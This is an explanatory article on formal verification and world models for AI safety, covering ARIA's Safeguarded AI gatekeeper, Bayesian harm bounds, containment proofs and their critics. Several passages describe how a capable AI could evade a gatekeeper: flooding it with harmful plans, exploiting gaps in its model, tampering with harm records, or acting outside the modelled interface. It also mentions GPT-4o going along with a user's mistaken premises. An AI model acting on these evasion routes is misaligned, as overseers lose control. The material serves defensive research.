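Waymo's testing, which includes extensive simulation, has missed some faults. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car drove into a telephone pole in Phoenix. The company said its software had underestimated the damage from hitting such a pole, and it recalled 672 cars to update the software and the map. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and said five of these came after an update that Waymo had said would fix the problem. Waymo issued another recall that December. It pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that its cars should have behaved better.

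It is unclear from these cases whether the simulator misrepresented the scene or the tests never included it. The remedy depends on which it was. More accurate physics would have helped the four-legged robot with the weak battery, but it would not help with a scene that nobody thought to simulate.

### What regulators require of virtual tests

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, allow manufacturers to submit virtual tests if they also submit a credibility assessment of the simulation tools. The assessment covers five properties:

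- what the tools can do and what risks come with using them
- how closely their results match real data
- whether the data and algorithms are sound
- what training and management their users need
- whether they suit the vehicle and the conditions it will drive in

The manufacturer must validate the simulation tools against physical tests, choose how to measure agreement and how much accuracy to require, and describe the remaining uncertainty. The regulation doesn't set a single maximum gap between simulated and physical results for all simulators.

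United Nations rules are similar. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It lets manufacturers use simulation, especially for situations that are difficult to create on a test track, but they must show that the tool is valid for that situation and that its results agree with physical tests. The UN forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. The draft requires a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and like the EU rules, it allows virtual tests only with a credibility assessment.

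These assessments can't supply the $\eta$ of a formal bound. The EU regulation gives an indicative safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. For journeys of one hour, a proof based on total variation would need $\eta$ below one in 10 million. Showing directly that a fleet meets the target would take about 30 million hours without a death. Regulators therefore use simulation alongside track tests, drives on public roads, audits of the manufacturer and reports of incidents after the vehicles go into service.

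## What role does the world model play in proposals for provably safe general AI?

Regulators accept a mixture of evidence about self-driving cars because nobody can prove that a car will never crash. Some researchers want a stricter standard for AI systems that could design drugs, run power grids or outthink the people in charge of them. Before such a system could act, its developer would have to prove that it is safe, or at least bound the risk. Either would require a world model that describes everything relevant the system could affect, in effect a much larger dynamics model.

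Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues brought these proposals together under one framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### The same parts as a control proof

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

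Formally, the world model is a function

$$m: S\times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O\times S)),$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The robust and interval Markov decision processes described earlier also use sets of distributions. The specification $\psi(\pi,m)$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy $\pi$ in a model $m$, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt, and the verifier calculates or bounds that number.

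| Part | Taxiing aircraft | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A network that steers from camera images | A system that writes code, designs or plans |
| Model | Equations of motion and an image generator | A world model that may include people, software and institutions |
| Requirement | Stay on the runway | A limit on the probability of harm |
| Proof | Reachable sets | A certificate from the verifier |

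Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model because, as in the lane example, safety usually depends on outcomes, which the AI's outputs alone don't determine.

The world model is much harder to write for a general AI, because the effect of an email or a piece of published code depends on how people react to it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The collision-avoidance benchmark does this for its pilot, allowing a few possible accelerations. A larger set is more likely to include what people really do, but it also makes the proof more likely to fail, because more of the possible behaviours could lead to disaster.

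The safety requirement is also harder to write for general AI. A car's distance from a wall is a number, but a rule against harming people needs definitions of harm and causation. Powerful AI will also create situations without precedent, so past data may be little help in predicting them.

The policy can stay a black box if the verifier checks each output instead of the network that produced it. Modelling the domain may be easier than understanding the AI that acts in it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well.

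### How strong could each component be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are their levels for the world model, with examples from the methods already described.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A policy that developers only test |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The Veo video simulator for robots |
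| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | No close example |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have audited in full | The lane equation with measured limits on $g$ |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | No example |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | The bound on lost return that holds for any dynamics |

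Level 1 adds what level 0 lacks, a learned simulator that predicts the consequences of an action. The simulator can be confidently wrong in new situations, and nobody can read its assumptions. At level 2, the system assigns probabilities to many candidate theories, and engineers can check whether it gives established scientific models non-negligible probability. At level 3, experts also read and challenge every assumption. Level 4 replaces their judgement with a proof from physics, which would require immense computation. The proof holds only where current physics is reliable, so the specification must also keep the system within those conditions. Level 5 needs no model, but such a guarantee is usually loose, as the any-dynamics bound showed.

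One system can use models at different levels, such as rigorous models of its own sensors and weaker ones of society. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. Level 3 seems more accurate by their own definitions, unless someone has proved that the equations follow from physics.

The model can also be slightly wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, they say, a property proved over $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The guarantee weakens quickly on long runs, as it does with CAROL's errors at each step.

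The specification has eight levels, numbered 0 to 7. Level 0 is no specification, level 1 is a panel of human judges, and level 2 is written instructions that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 is a hand-written rule for a limited property, such as staying in a lane. Level 4 consists of logical formulas that use neural networks to recognize human concepts, and level 5 consists of formulas that AI assembles from parts people have audited. Level 6 is a hand-written specification of a broad safety property, and level 7 would encode everything people want in every context.

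The higher levels matter because a capable AI will exploit any gap between a rule and its purpose. A simple proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once an AI optimizes against it. Learning the rule from human choices doesn't solve this, since even unlimited data usually fit several different sets of preferences. A whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, "the car doesn't collide" is easier to formalize than "the camera network recognizes every pedestrian".

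Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests, including automated attacks that use the network's internal workings. At levels 6 and 7, testing would cover every input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives one with a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 strong enough. For formal proofs, level 9 suffices because people only need to understand the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

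### How a gatekeeper would check an action

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, built a programme on this framework. Its first director, David Dalrymple, planned it around a "gatekeeper", a system that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and allows only those within agreed limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for machine-learning teams, describe roughly this procedure:

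1. Experts write a model of one domain and a safety specification, with help from AI, and audit both.
2. A powerful AI, which is too risky to deploy directly, works inside a secure box. It proposes a solution together with a certificate that the solution meets the specification.
3. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate.
4. If the check succeeds, the solution goes into use. If it fails, a backup policy takes over.

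In the lane example, suppose engineers have established that $g$ lies between 1.35 and 1.45. The sensor reads 0.6, so the true offset is between 0.5 and 0.7. If the AI proposes to hold course, the next offset in the worst case is $1.45\times0.7=1.015$, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the gatekeeper rejects the action. If the AI proposes a steering action of $-0.1$, the worst case is 0.915, and the gatekeeper accepts it. After a rejection, the car can fall back on its original policy, which the barrier proof covers.

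The gatekeeper's check doesn't depend on the AI's internals, so even a malicious AI couldn't push the car off the road as long as the dynamics model is accurate. But if the car is on ice, where $g$ is 1.7, the accepted action can take it off the road, to 1.09.

The gatekeeper also refuses some actions that would have been safe. If the true offset was 0.6, holding course would have taken the car only to 0.87. Better sensors would help here, but a gatekeeper for arbitrary programs must refuse some harmless ones if it never lets a dangerous one through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a dangerous behaviour and let every other program through.

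The backup policy must itself be safe, since switching off a car's controller at speed is dangerous. Dalrymple wants it to have stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations, accepting that it will do the task less well. His example specification limits the probability that the AI's controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two further precautions. Developers can approve the system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This shortens the horizon that each proof must cover. A monitor can also compare observations with the world model's predictions and hand control to the backup when they disagree, much as ModelPlex does for a water tank.

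### Trusting many theories instead of one

A gatekeeper could also use many models and judge each action by the highest risk that any plausible model assigns to it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach. If one of the plausible models is correct and all of them put the risk of an action below 1%, then the true risk is below 1%.

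Each theory in the committee is weighted by its posterior probability, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to its prior probability (its plausibility before any data) times the probability it assigned to the observed data. For an agent in a Markov decision process, a theory is mainly a transition model, so the committee is a collection of dynamics models.

The method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk among the theories it keeps. In the example below, four theories disagree about one action.

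| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 0.9% | 30% |
| D | 0.1% | 90% |

The probability-weighted average risk is 0.54%, so a gatekeeper with a 1% limit would accept the action if it used the average. The cautious bound depends on $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Bound on the risk | Prior the true theory needs for 95% confidence |
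|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B | 1% | Above 1, which is impossible |
| 0.005 | A, B, C | 30% | Above 0.1 |
| 0.0005 | All four | 90% | Above 0.01 |

The last column comes from the theorem's main condition. Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk never exceeds the bound, for any action at any time. The proof uses the same betting argument as the runtime monitors. One divided by the true theory's posterior probability can't rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Otherwise the true theory keeps a posterior probability of at least $\delta P(i^*)$. That is more than $\alpha$, so the method never drops it.

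The bound doesn't require independent data, and it allows the agent to change its behaviour as it learns. But the true theory has to be on the list from the start, with a prior that isn't too small. If every theory leaves out the road surface, as in the ice example, the bound doesn't cover ice.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a small game. A player chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and the game "explodes" if a single reward is too high. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the average rewards, which gives 1,024 possible theories, each with a prior of 1/1,024. They ran 10,000 games per setting. When $\alpha$ was very small, the method rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it rejected few actions and the player died often. Intermediate values performed much like the plain average. With these priors,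 the theorem gives a non-trivial guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, so the larger values had no useful guarantee. At large $\alpha$, the method usually underestimated the risk of actions that caused an explosion half the time.

The risk limit for each action also has to account for the length of the game, because a 10% risk of death per action gives the player a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds.

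A general AI might also interfere with how people record harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the method almost certainly keeps both. If tampering with the records is a harm under the first theory, the gatekeeper can then block the AI's first attempt to do so.

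This is far from a working gatekeeper for a general AI. Calculating the posterior over rich theories of the world is intractable, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate it. They leave open how to correct for the networks' errors and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit those errors.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024. The programme funded 22 theory projects on languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Nine teams began work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the AI that would write models and find proofs.

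Dalrymple restricted early applications to domains that people could realistically model. Scientists had to understand the domain already, measurements had to be practical, and predictions could not be too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. Candidates included balancing an electricity grid and managing a supply chain.

His larger aim was political. He argued that rival developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems kept more than 5% of the value of unrestricted ones.

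ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the required abilities without a specialized team. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA later also dropped the second round of physical applications, saying that rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

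Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is "less likely" and concentrates on making society more resilient. Gatekeeper-like designs, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup are certified as one system, remain possible later applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

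Cybersecurity comes first, partly because software is much easier to model than the physical or social world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity teams, defines the domain as code running on hardware that an attacker can reach only by sending it data. Such a system can in principle be specified exactly, but the model still has gaps because the official description of a processor is often hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. The definition also excludes stolen passwords, deceived employees and physical tampering. ARIA estimates that attacks within the definition account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

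Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. AI can now do much of the search for a proof, and a small checker can verify the proof, so the AI doesn't have to be trusted. As proofs take less work, Ammann expects the remaining trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA's call therefore pairs the teams that build verified software with an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks and the attackers then have a week to break the software. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects.

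Results with checked world models are still few and narrow. In a programme run by the US defence agency DARPA, formally verified software such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. This supports the software models used in the proofs, but not models of anything a general AI might do outside a computer. One of ARIA's application teams interviewed more than 80 drug industry professionals and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. ARIA's account of the project doesn't mention a proof that an AI is safe to operate in those supply chains.

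*Containment Verification* (2026) comes closer to a proof about a general AI. It models only the interface through which an AI agent's actions reach the outside world. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, which may attempt any action the interface can represent. The proof has the same form as a barrier proof. A second proof connects the interface model to a more detailed model of the software that enforces the rules, and the proof tool Dafny checks both proofs.

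The result therefore doesn't depend on the AI's training, prompts or motives. However, the proof assumes that every external effect of the deployed agent passes through the modelled interface. If the agent found another route, such as a network connection missing from the model, the proof would still be correct but wouldn't cover what the agent did there.

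## Can a model of the open world be trusted enough to carry a proof?

A containment proof covers only what happens up to the interface. Proving anything about what happens afterwards, when somebody reads the agent's email or runs its code, requires a model of the open world, and several researchers doubt that anyone can build one good enough. Their objections matter much more for some systems than for others, so it helps to test each one on both a controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid and a general assistant that can browse the internet, send messages and run code.

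### Is the world too complicated to model or measure?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) cites the Perseverance Mars rover as an example of what formal proofs have achieved so far. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on software that helped land the rover. The proof ruled out certain failures inside the program but did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

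Biology is even harder to model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed DNA synthesizers that come with safety proofs. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Such a simulation would also need starting data that we don't have. Google researchers have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and that map alone filled 1.4 petabytes.

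The main reply is that a proof can establish safety without predicting what will happen. In the lane example, one line of arithmetic showed that the car would stay safe forever, but didn't predict its path. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include their own uncertainty, so that a model can allow many outcomes and still rule out the harmful ones.

This works well for the grid. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls at a rate of

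$$\frac{50\,\Delta P}{2E}\ \text{hertz per second},$$

where $\Delta P$ is the shortfall in gigawatts, $E$ is the energy stored in the spinning generators in gigawatt-seconds, and 50 hertz is the normal frequency. Suppose engineers know only that $E$ is at least 120 and that no failure removes more than 1.5 gigawatts. The frequency then falls by at most 0.31 hertz per second. If reserves replace the lost power within two seconds, the frequency stays above 49.3 hertz. Suppose the grid starts cutting off customers at 48.8 hertz. The proof that this never happens doesn't say which power station will fail or when. It does depend on the limit of 1.5 gigawatts. If two stations of that size fail together, the frequency reaches 48.75 hertz before the reserves arrive.

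For the assistant, the model would have to list every outcome that could follow from a message or a program. If the model allows recipients to do anything a person could do, every message has a possible harmful outcome, so the verifier rejects all messages. Shortening the list requires the kind of knowledge that Dickson says nobody has.

DNA synthesis falls between these cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which mostly requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine. They also describe an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Dickson's argument is strong against the AI but weak against the synthesizer. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like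 a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's own model may be unreadable, and an attacker can pick the one plan whose outcome is easiest to predict. A gatekeeper could likewise approve only plans with predictable outcomes, but it would refuse most of what people want from a general assistant.

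### People and other AIs react

People respond to AI systems according to what they think of them, so a model of the open world, unlike a model of a power station, has to represent people's minds. It isn't even clear whose minds to include, because, as Dickson points out, a chatbot's developer can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email, a social media post or a political speech. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine earlier safety tests. It would equally undermine a model of drivers fitted to those tests.

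A proof that covers a whole set of possible human actions handles people's reactions to the system better than a forecast does. Even if a driver studies a self-driving car, or a rival AI tries to defeat it, the proof holds as long as their actions stay within the set.

Suppose the grid controller lowers the price of electricity at night, and a million cars respond by starting to charge at 7 kilowatts each. They add 7 gigawatts of demand at once, nearly five times the shortfall that the proof allows. The model therefore has to include the possibility that everyone responds together. Engineers could then limit the jump to 1.4 gigawatts, without knowing why people charge their cars, by having the controller offer the lower price to at most 200,000 cars at a time and wait for the reserves to recover before the next group.

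The framework's supporters largely concede that it does not suit a general-purpose assistant, at least for now. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview, Nora Ammann says that the framework isn't suited to producing a verifiably safe chatbot. She says it is meant for specific domains, with extra uncertainty where each domain meets the rest of the world. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the framework paper, says "not yet" and would start with areas such as power infrastructure and software, then let the verified areas spread and join up. He accepts that even one domain would take a massive effort, but expects better tools and greater public demand to make such efforts possible.

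Tests can't easily fill the gap. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 messages a day and the permitted risk of serious harm is one in 1,000 per year. The risk per message then has to be below about three in a billion. By the rule of three for tests with no failures, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 billion harmless messages. Even then, the result would cover only people who use the assistant as the test users did.

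Hatfield-Dodds doubts that developers can avoid the problem by building only narrow tools. Someone will ask a tool which action to take next, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run it in a loop, which makes it an agent. He also expects machine learning to keep outperforming verified software at many tasks, so people will keep using it. This is a good argument against relying on narrow systems alone, but a verified grid would still be harder for a badly behaved assistant to attack. Ammann similarly presents the framework as one part of a portfolio.

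### What if the definition of harm is wrong?

A perfect model doesn't help if engineers prove the wrong thing. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that a proof closes the gap between a program and its specification, but attackers can still exploit the gap between the specification and the world. They can also use side channels, such as information that leaks through a processor's power use. *A brief case for theorems*, written by a supporter of theorem-proving, gives "a deeply slim chance" to any strategy that needs specifications everyone agrees are right. People can disagree even about simple cases, such as Dickson's question of whether a genuine photograph presented out of context counts as misinformation.

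Even for a power grid, a frequency limit alone is not an adequate specification. A controller that must keep the frequency above 48.8 hertz can do so by adding 1.5 gigawatts of supply or by disconnecting 1.5 gigawatts of customers, including hospitals. The specification therefore also needs rules about who may lose power and for how long. Engineers can write these rules because they know who the customers are and how a power cut affects them, though they may still miss something.

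Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several remedies. A specification can be stricter than necessary, for example by forbidding the AI to influence anything outside its task. The AI should also be able to satisfy it completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. Other AIs can search for cases in which two draft specifications disagree, so that people can decide which draft is right.

All of these suit the grid, where a controller can fully satisfy a frequency limit and engineers can judge disputed cases. But for an assistant, a ban on outside influence would forbid sending email. The search for disagreements also misses any mistake that both drafts share, and shared mistakes are likely if the same people or the same AI wrote both.

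The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised a different objection, that a well-trained AI might have better judgement than anything people could write down. He had tried to persuade the model Claude 3 to write an attack program for a sympathetic purpose, such as disrupting military communications to prevent an atrocity. It wrote that it couldn't fully justify refusing, but still refused. Ammann replied that such training is valuable for systems that talk to people, but gives no quantitative guarantee for a system controlling a dam or a nuclear plant in a situation unlike its training. Both points seem right. An assistant's trained judgement may well be better than a written definition of harm, but it comes with no guaranteed limit on how often it fails.

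### Searching for the model's errors

Most engineering models don't face an opponent that looks for their mistakes, but a model used to check a capable AI's plans might. Suppose a gatekeeper wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. It would almost certainly stop a single harmful plan picked at random, but an AI that could submit a million different harmful plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved if the errors are independent. An AI with a more accurate model of the world than the gatekeeper's would need far fewer attempts.

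Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the models behind the proofs left out. As a remedy, they cite a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to build systems from simple parts, such as sensors, memory chips and processors. Each part would come with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering, and the proof for the whole system would build on the proofs for its parts.

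Better hardware would protect the gatekeeper itself but would not make its model of everything else more accurate. The grid model above tracks only frequency and leaves out the turbine shafts. A controller that switched power up and down at a shaft's natural frequency could make the shaft vibrate until it broke, even while the grid's frequency stayed within its limits. Engineers can prevent this without modelling the shaft in detail by limiting how fast the controller may change its output. The controller sends only a modest number of settings, so engineers can confine those settings to the range in which they have tested the model.

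An assistant outputs text and code, which cannot be confined to a tested range in a comparable way. A program that exploits an unknown flaw in someone else's server might consist entirely of requests that each look ordinary. To predict the damage, the world model would have to describe the server accurately enough to include the flaw. A gatekeeper could block all requests to unfamiliar servers, but the assistant would then lose general access to the internet.

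### Which machine does the proof describe?

People may also mistake a proof about a model for a proof about the world. Dickson gives the example of a DNA synthesizer delivered with a correct proof that it can't make anything dangerous. The buyer still has to establish that the machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits, no manufacturing defects and no hidden backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the machine it runs on. Dickson concludes that relying on such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, with access to source code and hardware designs that AI companies are unlikely to grant.

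A rival could check a system's safety certificate, but could not so easily check that the certified system is the one in use. This undercuts Dalrymple and colleagues' hope that rivals could verify safety certificates with little trust in one another, as with the checks that make nuclear treaties possible. ARIA's revised thesis treats this problem as unsolved. In it, Ammann writes that a proof's value is limited by how many parties are willing to act on it. She suggests starting with supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the private details behind it.

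Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the difficulty, because the developer must now show that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to list specific threats and explain why each one is or isn't a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so regulators and the public can challenge them. A list of threats also makes assumptions explicit, but it provides no way to calculate their consequences.

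This reply holds only if someone can test the assumptions. Grid engineers can measure the stored energy, time the reserves and inspect the control room. An assistant's user can't run comparable tests, and even its developer can't measure how the public will react to a new ability.

Dickson also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of zero, when real engineering produces only estimates. That is fair for some of their claims, but the framework also allows upper limits on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the framework to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that imperfect models can make structures much safer, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI system, unlike a bridge, might look for errors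 in the model.

### What changes when proofs are cheap?

In 2024 Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but saw little sign that it would help much with modelling. He expected major help with modelling only from superintelligent AI, which he thought would come too late. He was right about proofs. By late 2026 AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics, so the years people spent verifying the seL4 kernel are no longer a good guide to how much work a proof takes.

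Two technical objections about the difficulty of producing proofs remain, and neither is decisive. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. That makes a fast method for all cases very unlikely, but engineers can design a particular system so that its proof is easy to find. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. A gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking the outputs instead of the network. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes another approach, in which an automated method turns what a network has learned into Python code and his team then proves the code correct. His example, which he calls a toy, was a network that adds numbers.

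Making proofs easier to produce helps the grid much more than the assistant. A famous open problem usually has a short statement that experts have agreed on for decades, so it is clear what to prove. Engineers can write a statement for the grid using equations, measured limits and rules about customers, but nobody has written one worth proving for the assistant, and a better prover doesn't supply it.

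Once proofs are easy to produce, most of the trust rests on the specifications and assumptions, as Ammann expects, and a small mistake there can do great damage. Suppose one part of a long grid model states that demand never exceeds 40 gigawatts, and another that it reaches 45 on the coldest day. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker will accept a proof that the grid is safe and also a proof that it isn't. A powerful prover is more likely than a person to run into the contradiction and use it. Engineers can use the prover to check the model by asking it to prove something absurd, such as that the grid would keep running without any power stations. A successful proof would show that the model contains an error.

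### Can people audit a model that an AI wrote?

AI can now also do much of the work of writing the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which people might be able to read because the language models learned from human code. They propose checking a learned model against established science, and translating a theory into plain language and back to see how much changes. These checks test whether a model is readable and agrees with existing science, but they can't show how much energy the generators on a particular grid store, which somebody still has to measure.

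Omissions are the hardest errors to find by reading. An auditor can spot a wrong equation, but nothing on the page shows that a turbine shaft is missing, just as nothing in the car's model showed that ice was missing. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and lists these tools among the capabilities the programme hopes to see developed.

One could measure how well such an audit works by planting errors. Suppose engineers put 20 known errors into a model, some by deleting parts of it, and the auditors find 18 of these and 9 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the model had about 10 and the auditors missed one. The estimate is too optimistic if genuine errors are harder to find, and the method can't cover an effect that nobody knows about.

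Auditors of a very large model will probably need AI to explain it to them, and the AI may reinforce their misunderstandings. Labenz prepared for his interview with Ammann and Goldhaber by discussing their paper with GPT-4o. He had misunderstood parts of the framework, and GPT-4o went along with his mistaken premises instead of correcting them. He says he was still confused about important parts until his guests corrected him about half an hour into the interview. This is one anecdote about an older AI model, but an auditor who misreads a specification could easily be misled in the same way.

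Counterexamples are safer than explanations, because an auditor can check them without trusting the AI that found them. If an AI finds that the grid model rules out two power stations failing in the same second, a grid engineer can say whether they really could. If an AI describes how a stranger might misuse one of the assistant's answers, an auditor can often see that the misuse is possible, but nobody has the experience to say when the list of such misuses is complete.
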